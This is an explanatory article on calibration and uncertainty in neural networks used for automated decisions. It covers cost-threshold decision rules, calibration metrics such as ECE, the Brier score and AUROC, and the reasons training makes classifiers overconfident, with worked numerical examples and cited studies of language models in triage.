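# Uncertainty in neural networks for automated decisions, and the problem of building calibrated learning agents

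## What an automated decision needs from a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Banks use neural networks to screen card payments, and hospitals use them to read scans. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, now recommend decisions and increasingly carry them out. All of these systems make mistakes, so researchers study how to estimate the chance that each output is wrong, how reliable those estimates are, and what a person or program should do with them. The central property is calibration. A network is calibrated when, for example, the events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time.

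*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave policy readers an early account of the goal of building systems that "know what they don't know". A driverless car, for example, could sound an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. It would then be useful where it drives well and, if the response to the alarm is safe, harmless where it does not. That response depends on how decisions are made as much as on the network.

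### From scores to probabilities

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of answers. Take one that reads a scan and has two answers, disease and no disease. Its last layer produces a raw score for each answer. These scores, the logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to one. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

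pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for answer i, and the sum runs over all the answers. If the logit for disease is 0 and the logit for no disease is 2.94, their exponentials are 1 and about 19, so the softmax gives 5% for disease and 95% for no disease. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them. A classifier that outputs only a label gives the more probable answer, "no disease", and discards the 5% probability of disease.

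Training gives us a reason to treat these numbers as probabilities. For each training example, the procedure computes the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. The loss is 0.05 if the network assigns 95% to the true label and 3.00 if it assigns 5%. Suppose a group of scans all produce the same logits, and 15 in every 100 of those patients have the disease. Giving each patient a 5% chance of disease produces an average loss of 0.49, while giving each a 15% chance produces 0.42, the lowest average possible. The logarithmic loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

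Rudner and Toner point out that the loss discourages confident errors on the training data to some extent but does not guarantee calibrated predictions. They add that the softmax creates a second problem. A network that reads handwritten zip codes has ten possible answers per digit. If someone feeds it a picture of a squashed bug, it must still divide 100% of the probability among the ten digits, because it has no option for "none of the above".

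### From probabilities to actions

In an example from Rudner and Toner, a classifier labels two patients healthy, though one has a 0.1% chance of disease and the other a 30% chance. A doctor would probably order different tests for them, but the label leaves out the probability of disease, which the doctor needs to choose the tests.

Decision theory specifies what that is. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, describes a decision by four things: a hidden state (the patient has the disease or does not), an observation (the scan), an action (treat or withhold treatment), and a utility, which is a number for how good each action is in each state. The expected utility of an action is its utility in each state, weighted by the probability of that state given the observation, and summed:

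U(a | o) = Σₛ p(s | o) · u(s, a)

The rule is to take the action with the largest value of this sum. Simeone shows that a decision-maker who cares about the average result needs nothing from the observation, here the scan, beyond correct probabilities p(s | o). A decision-maker who mainly wants protection from bad outcomes can instead use a set of states that contains the true one at a chosen rate.

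Simeone calls the decision-maker an "agent", and his agent acts once. Elsewhere, the word usually means a system that pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions and observing their results, such as a program that orders a blood test, reads the result and then decides about treatment.

For a single yes-or-no decision the rule reduces to one number. Write p for the probability of disease, C_FN for the cost of missing a disease (a false negative) and C_FP for the cost of a needless treatment (a false positive), and let correct decisions cost nothing. Treatment is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C_FP. Withholding is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p · C_FN. Treatment is the cheaper choice when

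(1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN

Adding p · C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the cost threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed disease has a loss of 9 and a needless treatment has a loss of 1, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), and the right policy is to treat every patient whose probability of disease exceeds 10%. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so losses of 900 and 100 give the same threshold.

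The standard reference in machine learning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). When errors have different costs, the best action often suits the less likely state. For example, a patient with a 15% chance of disease is probably healthy but should still get the treatment. Elkan notes that classifiers built for accuracy implicitly use a threshold of 50%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states that this threshold is right only when both errors cost the same.

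Costs can also vary from case to case, which changes the threshold. In Elkan's example of card payments, a bank gains 20 dollars by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses 20 by refusing a legitimate one. If the bank approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount when it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a payment of 100 dollars when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a payment of 1,000 dollars when it exceeds about 4%.

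A zero for a correct decision means only that no other action would have been better in that case. Treating a sick patient, for example, is not free. Elkan criticises the cost table in a well-known set of loan data, which assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, 5 to lending to one who defaults, and 0 otherwise. A refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whichever kind of customer it turned away, so the table gives wrong totals when used as a set of accounts. Under either this table or a correct one, however, the bank should refuse when the risk of default exceeds one in six. Measuring each action against the best one available in the same state doesn't change how the actions compare.

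The physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced a form of this rule for medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If B is 9 and H is 1, the threshold is again 10%. Clinicians have rarely used the model, partly because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice.

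The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the relative harm of the two errors from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would choose a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Another patient might put the ratio at ten, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes it as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. Someone has to supply the ratio, because a network cannot learn it from scans and diagnoses alone, which record who was ill but not how much each error matters.

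A system can also abstain, which means declining to answer or act, often by passing the case to a person. Abstention is compared with the other actions and has its own cost. It can matter a good deal. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on 15,000 questions with unequal error costs, half of which called for a refusal. Three models each answered about 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but their utility scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

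### Where the decision goes wrong

If 15% of the patients to whom the network gives a 5% chance of disease actually have it, the system still withholds treatment, because 5% is below the threshold of 10%. In every 100 such patients it misses 15 cases, each with a loss of 9, for an average loss of 1.35 per patient. Treating all 100 would have meant 85 needless treatments, each with a loss of 1, for an average loss of 0.85 per patient. The inaccurate probability therefore adds 0.50 to the average loss per patient.

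An output of 12% would also have been wrong, but harmless, because 12% and 15% fall on the same side of the threshold. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, point out more generally that confidence needs to be accurate only near the threshold when the decision and its consequences are fixed. A network that serves many users, for whom errors have different consequences, needs accurate confidence over a wider range.

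A system can incur the same extra loss of 0.50 even when the network's probability is correct. If the network gives a 15% risk but the system weights both errors equally, its threshold is 50%, so it withholds treatment and the expected loss is 1.35. The expected loss is also 1.35 if the probability and the losses assigned to the errors are both right but the system fails to combine them, as when a language model reports a 15% risk, repeats the losses correctly and then recommends no treatment. Nobody could tell from the untreated patients alone whether the fault lay in the probability, in the losses or in the step from both to an action. The first fault requires better probabilities, the second explicit losses and the third reliable arithmetic.

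*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures part of this separation. Regret is the extra expected cost of the chosen action over the best one, calculated with the true probability. Belief loss is the regret that would follow from acting correctly on the reported probability, and the optimisation residual is regret minus belief loss. The network that outputs 5% and withholds treatment has a belief loss of 0.50 and no residual. The language model that reports 15% and withholds treatment has no belief loss and a residual of 0.50. A system that reports 5% but treats anyway has a residual of −0.50, because its two errors cancel and its regret is zero. The paper has no separate term for wrong costs because every prompt states the costs, so any regret from applying different ones would be counted in the residual.

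The test covered five families of language models and used small tables of data with a known right answer. The balance between belief loss and residuals depended on the model and on how much reasoning it wrote out before answering. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.5 had no regret on the easiest problems. For models that did this well, regret on harder problems came mainly from belief loss. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had large residuals even on the easy problems. Even when given the probability, it chose the action that followed from it only 87% to 90% of the time.

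Smaller models do much worse at this step. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six models with 2 to 12 billion weights on 200 cases from fields such as finance and medicine. They asked each model for a probability from the evidence alone, then presented the same evidence with five pairs of costs in eight wordings. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Adding costs to the prompt also changed the probabilities, although the evidence was the same. When the researchers left out a cost, so that no threshold existed, the models correctly identified what information was present or missing in only 11% to 43% of cases.

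Training on worked calculations brought the contradictions below 2% for three of the six models, but only on wordings used in training. When the losses are known and the choice is binary, ordinary software can compare the probability p with the threshold without error, so the network only has to supply p.

The clearest evidence that weighting errors wrongly is a separate fault comes from medicine. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in 2026 that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, missed more than half of the emergencies in a set of written cases. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) re-examined 576 of those cases, including 64 emergencies. The service had caught 48% of the emergencies and unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital.

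When the researchers asked several models for the probability that a case was an emergency, the models gave the emergency a higher probability than the non-emergency in 95% to 99% of pairs. These models included GPT-5-mini, which reportedly runs the service, so poor medical knowledge does not seem to be the main problem. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from giving missed emergencies too little weight relative to unnecessary referrals. This does not explain all of it, because the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers also had no access to the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested.

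Stating the costs helps only if the model applies them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred the costs that best explained models' diagnoses. Every model they tested, including GPT-5, had trouble describing those costs or switching to the ones a user asked for. Some newer models did better in the triage study. GPT-5.4 followed the requested cost ratios closely, while Claude Fable 5 moved toward them but not as far as asked.

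Researchers disagree about how often models fail to act on their probabilities. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often express their uncertainty accurately but then act as if errors hardly mattered, even under severe penalties. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the decision thresholds of weaker models shifted with the wording of a problem, an effect largely absent in the strongest models. Model strength probably explains part of the disagreement, and the kind of task may explain some of the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts for work they might fail at. Their choices were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, so a bad decision by such a model would likely come from a bad estimate.

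## What calibration means, how it is measured and what it leaves out

A cost threshold needs accurate probabilities, but nobody can check a probability on a single patient. If a network gives a patient a 70% chance of disease, the patient turns out to be either ill or healthy, so the probability differs from the outcome by 0.3 or 0.7. We can check probabilities over many patients, and this tests whether they are calibrated.

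### Calibration for one event

Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let f(X) be the probability that the network outputs for an input X. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give the standard definition. The network is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

The left side is the average of Y over all inputs that receive the same output, which is how often the event happens among them. The two sides must be equal at every value the network outputs.

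The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the UK Met Office's explanation that an 80% chance of rain means that, over many days with that forecast, rain should fall in your garden on about 80% of them. A single dry day therefore does not make the forecast wrong.

The definition averages over everyone who receives a given output, so it can hide large differences between them. Suppose a network gives 200 patients a 70% risk of a disease, but the true risk is 50% for half of them and 90% for the other half. About 140 of them have the disease, so the network is calibrated at 70%, even though 70% is the wrong risk for every patient. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a 2026 ICLR Blogposts article for the machine-learning conference, explains that researchers settle for the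 average because checking the probability for one input would require many outcomes for that same input. For a rain forecast, that would mean replaying the same day many times.

### Calibration with several answers

Most classifiers choose among more than two answers, and for these, calibration has at least three definitions, of increasing strength. The weakest considers only the network's top answer and treats the network's confidence as the probability that this answer is correct. Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which set off much of the current research, used this definition.

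Suppose a network sorts skin images into moles, warts and melanomas. It labels 100 images "mole" with 80% confidence and is right on 95 of them. It labels another 100 "melanoma" with 80% confidence and is right on 65. Overall it is right on 160 of 200, or 80%, so its top answers are calibrated. But a doctor who reads "melanoma, 80%" should put the chance of melanoma at 65%. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) shows that a classifier's top answers can be calibrated overall even when its confidence is badly wrong for every class.

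Class-wise calibration is stricter because it applies the definition for one event to each answer separately. It would therefore expose the errors on moles and melanomas, but errors can still cancel within a class. For example, a model might give a 20% chance of melanoma to two equally large groups of images, with "mole" as the likely alternative in the first group and "wart" in the second. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second are melanomas, the 20% is correct on average, even though it is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

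Calibration of the whole probability vector rules this out, because it requires every answer's frequency to match its probability for each combination of probabilities the network outputs, but it is very hard to verify. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of cases needed to tell a fully calibrated network from one far from calibrated grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* describes verification as infeasible with as few as four or five answers.

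Most published results therefore concern the top answer, but a decision may depend on the probability of another answer. A model that labels a patient's image "mole" with 85% confidence may assign the other 15% to melanoma, which is above a treatment threshold of 10%. Calibration of the top answer doesn't guarantee that the 15% is calibrated. An agent can also be calibrated about each of its steps without being calibrated about the success of the whole run, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

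### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

A network rarely outputs the same probability twice, so researchers group predictions with similar probabilities into bins. A reliability diagram has one point per bin, with the average probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. For a calibrated network, the points lie on the diagonal. When the diagram plots confidence in the top answer, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

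*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends placing each point at the average confidence in its bin, because the middle of the bin can mislead when the cases cluster at one end. Error bars also help, because a bin with few cases gives an unreliable frequency. The diagram alone does not show how many cases each bin holds. Guo and colleagues print a histogram of confidences above theirs.

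Measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Silva Filho and colleagues redraw 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. With ten bins, the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49% look too low, because rain followed eight of them, or 53%. With two bins, that error disappears, because the 86 forecasts below 50% average 28% if each counts as the middle of its range, and rain followed 25 of them, or 29%.

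The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin m, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence, ignore its sign, and weight it by the share of cases in the bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a network gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are correct, and 100 answers at 60%, of which 55 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Each bin holds half the cases, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. For high-risk uses, some researchers instead report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap, or 0.10 in this example.

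If 65 of the answers at 60% were correct instead, the network would be underconfident in that group and overconfident in the other. The ECE would still be 0.075 with two bins, but it would fall to 0.025 with one, because the errors would partly cancel, leaving average confidence at 75% and accuracy at 72.5%. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case, in which a classifier makes 450 predictions at 52% confidence, all wrong, and 550 at 58%, all correct. With ten bins of equal width, every prediction falls in the bin from 50% to 60%, and the ECE is 0.003. If the two groups had separate bins, it would be 0.465.

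### Why the estimate is unreliable

Narrower bins reduce this cancellation, but they hold fewer cases, so random variation can look like miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated network gives 50 answers at 80% confidence, all in one bin, it might get 37 right in one sample and 43 in another. Both results add to the ECE, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.045 even though the true error is zero. With 5,000 answers it would be about 0.0045.

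Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, tested estimates of calibration error on simulated data, for which they knew the true error. They based the simulations on the outputs of ten image classifiers and used the usual 15 bins of equal width. The ECE was too high on average for perfectly calibrated models. In a separate simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 10% were reliably detectable.

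Bins with equal numbers of cases gave consistently less biased estimates of calibration error than bins of equal width. Networks are usually very confident, so most cases fall into the top one or two equal-width bins. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an optimal number of bins, which grows with the cube root of the sample size. Even with that number, the bound on the estimate's bias shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

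These details can affect which method looks best. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight ways of correcting one image classifier's probabilities, using 32 variants of the calibration error. A method that corrected each class separately came first when they also measured the error class by class, but sixth on the standard ECE. They then varied only the number of bins, from 10 to 50, and compared the resulting rankings. The average rank correlation (1 means identical rankings, 0 unrelated ones) was 0.37 for bins of equal width and 0.59 for bins with equal numbers of cases.

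*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that, after a standard correction, whether more accurate models had higher or lower ECE depended on the number of bins.

Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether the ECE is a reliable guide to choosing a correction method. For each of ten models, they used it to choose among three methods and compared the result with the choice implied by smooth curves fitted to the data. The two choices matched for three of the ten models. They matched for seven when the ECE was replaced by a measure that uses equal-sized bins, as many as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Ten models is a small sample, and the fitted curves are themselves estimates, but a difference of a percentage point or two between methods on a few thousand cases is weak evidence that one is better.

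Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Chatterjee and Barber adapt an earlier proof that no method can accurately estimate a version of the calibration error that squares the gaps for all possible data. If the network's outputs cover a continuous range around 50%, then for any method and any sample size there is some pattern of outcomes for which the average estimate is off by at least 0.125. This is because the true frequency could vary between neighbouring probabilities too finely for the sample to show. It probably varies more smoothly for trained classifiers, so the result is mainly a reason to state the assumptions behind an estimate.

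Their own measure, rankECE, needs no bins. It sorts the cases by predicted probability, computes each case's error (the outcome minus the probability), multiplies the errors of neighbours and averages the products. If the network is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel out on average. If its probabilities are too high in some range, neighbouring errors there tend to both be negative, so their products are positive on average. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and falls well below it only if the true frequencies change sharply between nearby probabilities.

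*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error another way, by fitting a correction to the probabilities on part of the data and measuring how much it reduces the loss on the rest. This works because calibration error, measured with a proper scoring rule, equals the loss that the best possible correction would remove. No fitted correction beats the best one, so on average this estimate, too, cannot exceed the true error. The paper also extends the method to the ordinary, unsquared gap.

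### The Brier score and its three parts

Even when ECE is measured perfectly, a network can score zero with confidence that carries no information about which of its answers are wrong. The network in the worked example was right 135 times out of 200, or 67.5%. If it reported 67.5% confidence for every answer, its ECE would fall from 0.075 to zero. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) cites a finding by Chidambaram and Ge that always outputting the average confidence can beat established correction methods on standard calibration metrics.

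The ECE permits this because it is not a proper scoring rule, unlike the logarithmic loss. The other common proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. To see why the score is proper, take a group of cases that all receive the probability p and in which the event happens with frequency q. Their average score is

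q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the best score comes from setting p equal to q.

Averaging this expression over all groups leads to a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps. Write wₖ for the share of cases in group k, pₖ and qₖ for its probability and frequency, and ȳ for the overall frequency, known as the base rate. Then

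Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first sum, called reliability, is a squared calibration error, so despite its name, lower is better. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups' frequencies differ from the base rate, and higher is better. The final term depends only on the base rate, which the forecaster can't control. The equation is exact when every case in a group has the same predicted probability, and approximate when the groups are bins that span a range of probabilities.

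In the worked example, reliability is 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00625. The frequencies of 80% and 55% each lie 12.5 points from the base rate, so resolution is 0.0156. The base-rate term is 0.675 × 0.325 = 0.2194. The Brier score is therefore 0.0063 − 0.0156 + 0.2194 = 0.210. Always predicting 67.5% gives no calibration error and no resolution, for a Brier score of 0.219. The overconfident network therefore does slightly better than this constant prediction on the Brier score, but worse on the ECE.

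Replacing 90% with 80% and 60% with 55% would remove the calibration error and lower the score to 0.204. No other pair of numbers for the same two groups would give a lower score. *Calibeating* (2022) defines this minimum as the refinement score. Reducing it further would require distinguishing between cases within each group.

In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) extended the decomposition to all strictly proper scores and to events with more than two outcomes. A single score still mixes calibration with resolution. Scores from data with different base rates are also not comparable, because almost any cautious forecaster gets a low Brier score when the event is rare.

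### Calibration and discrimination

Resolution is one measure of discrimination, the separation of cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. A more common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened has a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The triage study by Yamin, Kelly and colleagues used AUROC to compare emergencies with non-emergencies.

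The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. The ICLR Blogposts article illustrates the difference with an image classifier that is right half the time and four models that estimate the probability that its answer is correct. The first model outputs 50% for every image. The second outputs 60% for half the images and 40% for the rest, which matches the classifier's accuracy in each half. The third divides the images better and outputs 80% for one half and 20% for the other, which again matches the accuracy. The fourth uses the same division as the third but outputs 90% and 70%, so it is overconfident in both halves.

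The measures defined above come out as follows.

| Probabilities for the two halves | Accuracy in each half | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy if the system keeps only the better half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 90% and 70% | 80% and 20% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 80% |

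The first three models have the same ECE, though one is useless for finding errors and another is quite good at it. The last two have the same AUROC, though anyone who took 70% at face value would be badly misled. The 90/70 model has the worst Brier score of the four, worse even than the constant model, because the score penalises the probabilities as stated, regardless of how useful they would be once corrected. Which measure best predicts the value of decisions depends on how bad each possible outcome is and on how a system uses the probabilities.

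The post describes calibration and discrimination as orthogonal, which is right for any correction that keeps the cases in the same order, such as turning 90% into 80% and 70% into 20%. Corrections that treat groups of cases differently can change both. In the skin example, all 200 answers had a confidence of 80%, so confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones and the AUROC was 0.5. Correcting the confidence to 95% for moles and 65% for melanomas raises the AUROC to about 0.73.

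### What calibration offers a decision-maker

According to the ICLR Blogposts article, the practical benefit of calibration is being able to estimate average loss without labels (the true outcomes). The network's probability gives the expected loss of the action chosen in each case. If the network is calibrated, the average of these expected losses is an unbiased estimate of the true average loss.

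With the earlier losses of 9 for a missed disease and 1 for a needless treatment, a hospital with 1,000 new scans can compare treatment policies before any diagnosis is confirmed. In this example, the network gives 900 patients a 5% risk and 100 patients a 40% risk. Treating only those above the 10% threshold has an expected loss of 900 × 0.05 × 9 = 405 from missed cases and 100 × 0.60 × 1 = 60 from needless treatments, or 0.465 per patient. Treating everyone has an expected loss of 0.915 per patient.

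If the true risk in the larger group is 15%, treating only the 100 patients leads to a loss of 1.275 per patient, while treating everyone leads to a loss of 0.825. The hospital would then have chosen the worse policy because its estimate was very wrong.

If a model is calibrated but does not discriminate between cases, its users can accurately estimate their results, but those results will be poor. A network that predicted the base rate of 8.5% for all 1,000 patients would be calibrated. Since 8.5% is below the threshold, the hospital would treat nobody and correctly expect a loss of 0.765 per patient, which is 0.30 more than with the network that separates the two groups. The post gives a similar example of a bank whose calibrated but undiscriminating model reliably predicts that the bank cannot make money from lending.

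The post concludes from this that calibration does not "in any way guarantee" good performance on individual decisions, which is slightly too strong. Among patients who receive the same output from a calibrated network, the cost threshold selects the action with the lower average cost. Over many patients, the policy therefore cannot have a higher average cost than treating everyone or treating no one. How much lower its cost is depends on discrimination, and the action can still be wrong for any one patient.

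### Passing doubtful cases to a doctor

Papers on calibration often begin with safety. Guo and colleagues, for example, write that a diagnostic network should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low, and that it should therefore provide calibrated confidence. The post argues that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because passing on doubtful cases works only if the network is less confident on the cases it gets wrong, and that is discrimination rather than calibration.

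The four models in the table show this. The model that always predicts 50% gives the hospital no basis for choosing which scans to pass on. If the hospital passes on the worse half, accuracy on the scans it keeps is 60% with the 60/40 model and 80% with the 80/20 model. These three models are all perfectly calibrated. The overconfident 90/70 model does as well as the 80/20 model if the hospital passes on every scan scored below 80%.

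However, the hospital needs labelled cases to find that cut-off. Suppose it has none and wants 80% accuracy on the scans the network keeps. The 90/70 model's confidence averages 80% over all the scans, so the hospital would keep them all and get 50% accuracy. With calibrated probabilities, it would have made the right choice without labels.

The post traces the confusion partly to a change in the event being predicted. Earlier work mostly dealt with binary classifiers, and researchers routinely measured how well these separated the two outcomes. Once the event became "the answer is correct", papers reported the classifier's accuracy and ECE, but often not how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

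Calibration is also useful even when labels are available, because a cut-off chosen from labelled cases has to be chosen again whenever there is a change in how serious each kind of error is. As Silva Filho and colleagues note, calibrated probabilities work with every cut-off, so a hospital can move its cut-off from 10% to 20% without new data.

The argument for doing without labels depends on a network that has already been calibrated on labelled cases, which may come from another hospital or an earlier year. If the patients differ, the probabilities may no longer match the frequencies, and the hospital cannot discover this from its unlabelled scans alone. The post mentions this weakness only briefly.

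## Why training leaves neural networks miscalibrated

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with the logarithmic loss were often badly overconfident, even though this loss is a proper scoring rule and minimising it should make a network output true probabilities.

In the earlier example, an output of 15% gave the lowest average loss only because the network had to give all 100 patients the same probability. A large network can tell its training scans apart, so it can output nearly 100% for the 15 patients labelled "disease" and nearly 0% for the other 85. Its average loss on those scans is then close to zero instead of 0.42. But new patients differ from those in the training data, and the network will be wrong about some of them while still giving extreme probabilities.

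### Confidence after the network fits the labels

The margin between two answers is the difference between their logits. With two possible answers and a margin of Δ, the network's confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), so a margin of 2 gives 88%. If training triples all the logits, the margin becomes 6 and confidence rises to 99.8%, but none of the network's answers change.

Raising the margin from 2 to 6 on a training image that the network already labels correctly cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.002, so training favours the larger margin. Suppose the network is right on 88% of new images and has a margin of 2 on all of them. This margin corresponds to 88% confidence, so the network is calibrated, and its average loss is 0.37. With a margin of 6, the loss on each wrong answer rises from 2.1 to 6.0, and the average loss on new images nearly doubles, to 0.72.

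The same happens with more than two answers. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) shows that confidence rises with the margin over each rival answer, as long as the top answer stays the same. Once a network can label every training image correctly, no finite set of logits minimises the logarithmic loss, because larger logits always reduce it further. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) attributes severe overconfidence in standard classifiers to this. According to *No Free Efficiency*, growing margins increase the calibration error where the network is already overconfident and its accuracy has stopped improving, but they do not by themselves imply worse calibration.

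The choice of loss has a large effect on the size of the logits. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) trained small networks with predictive coding, a brain-inspired method, and compared the logarithmic loss (also called cross-entropy) with squared error. The average length of the logit vector was 11.5 with the logarithmic loss and 0.78 with squared error, which does not reward logits for overshooting their targets. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well under both losses, with an AUROC of 0.842 for the logarithmic loss and 0.836 for squared error. *Socrates Loss* (2026) reports that, under the logarithmic loss, the network's weights grew sharply at the point in training when miscalibration began.

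### The experiments of 2017

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network of an older design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. Most of the other networks they tested, including some that classified text, had an ECE between 4% and 10%. This was surprising because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found in 2005 that the neural networks of the time were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no questions.

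To look for the cause, the researchers varied one feature of the networks at a time. Adding layers to a ResNet, or adding filters (pattern detectors) to each layer, tended to reduce classification errors but substantially increased the ECE. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training faster and more stable, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated.

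The last experiment varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in a 110-layer ResNet. Calibration kept improving as the penalty grew, well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will tend to set it too low for good calibration. The improvement fits the account of growing logits, because smaller weights generally produce smaller logits. The researchers said they could not claim that any of these features causes miscalibration.

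Their record of a single training run is more direct evidence. After 250 passes through the training images, they made the adjustments to the weights ten times smaller, and both the error rate and the logarithmic loss on test images dropped at once. The loss then began to rise again, a sign of overfitting, while the error rate continued to fall, from 29% to 27%. The extra training made the network's answers more accurate but its probabilities worse. Stopping when the loss was lowest would have prevented this decline in the probabilities, but accuracy would have been about two percentage points lower.

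### Later image classifiers

The trend for larger, more accurate networks to be more overconfident did not hold for all later designs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families in 2021, using ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Two of the newest families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks. Unlike LeNet and ResNets, neither relies on convolution, which slides the same small filters across the whole image.

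Some of the old pattern remained within families. Larger models usually had slightly higher calibration error along with better accuracy, and so did models with longer pretraining (training on a large general dataset before the final task). More pretraining data had no consistent effect. After a standard correction, one ResNet had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Since neither size nor pretraining explained the differences between families, the paper suggested that architecture was a major factor.

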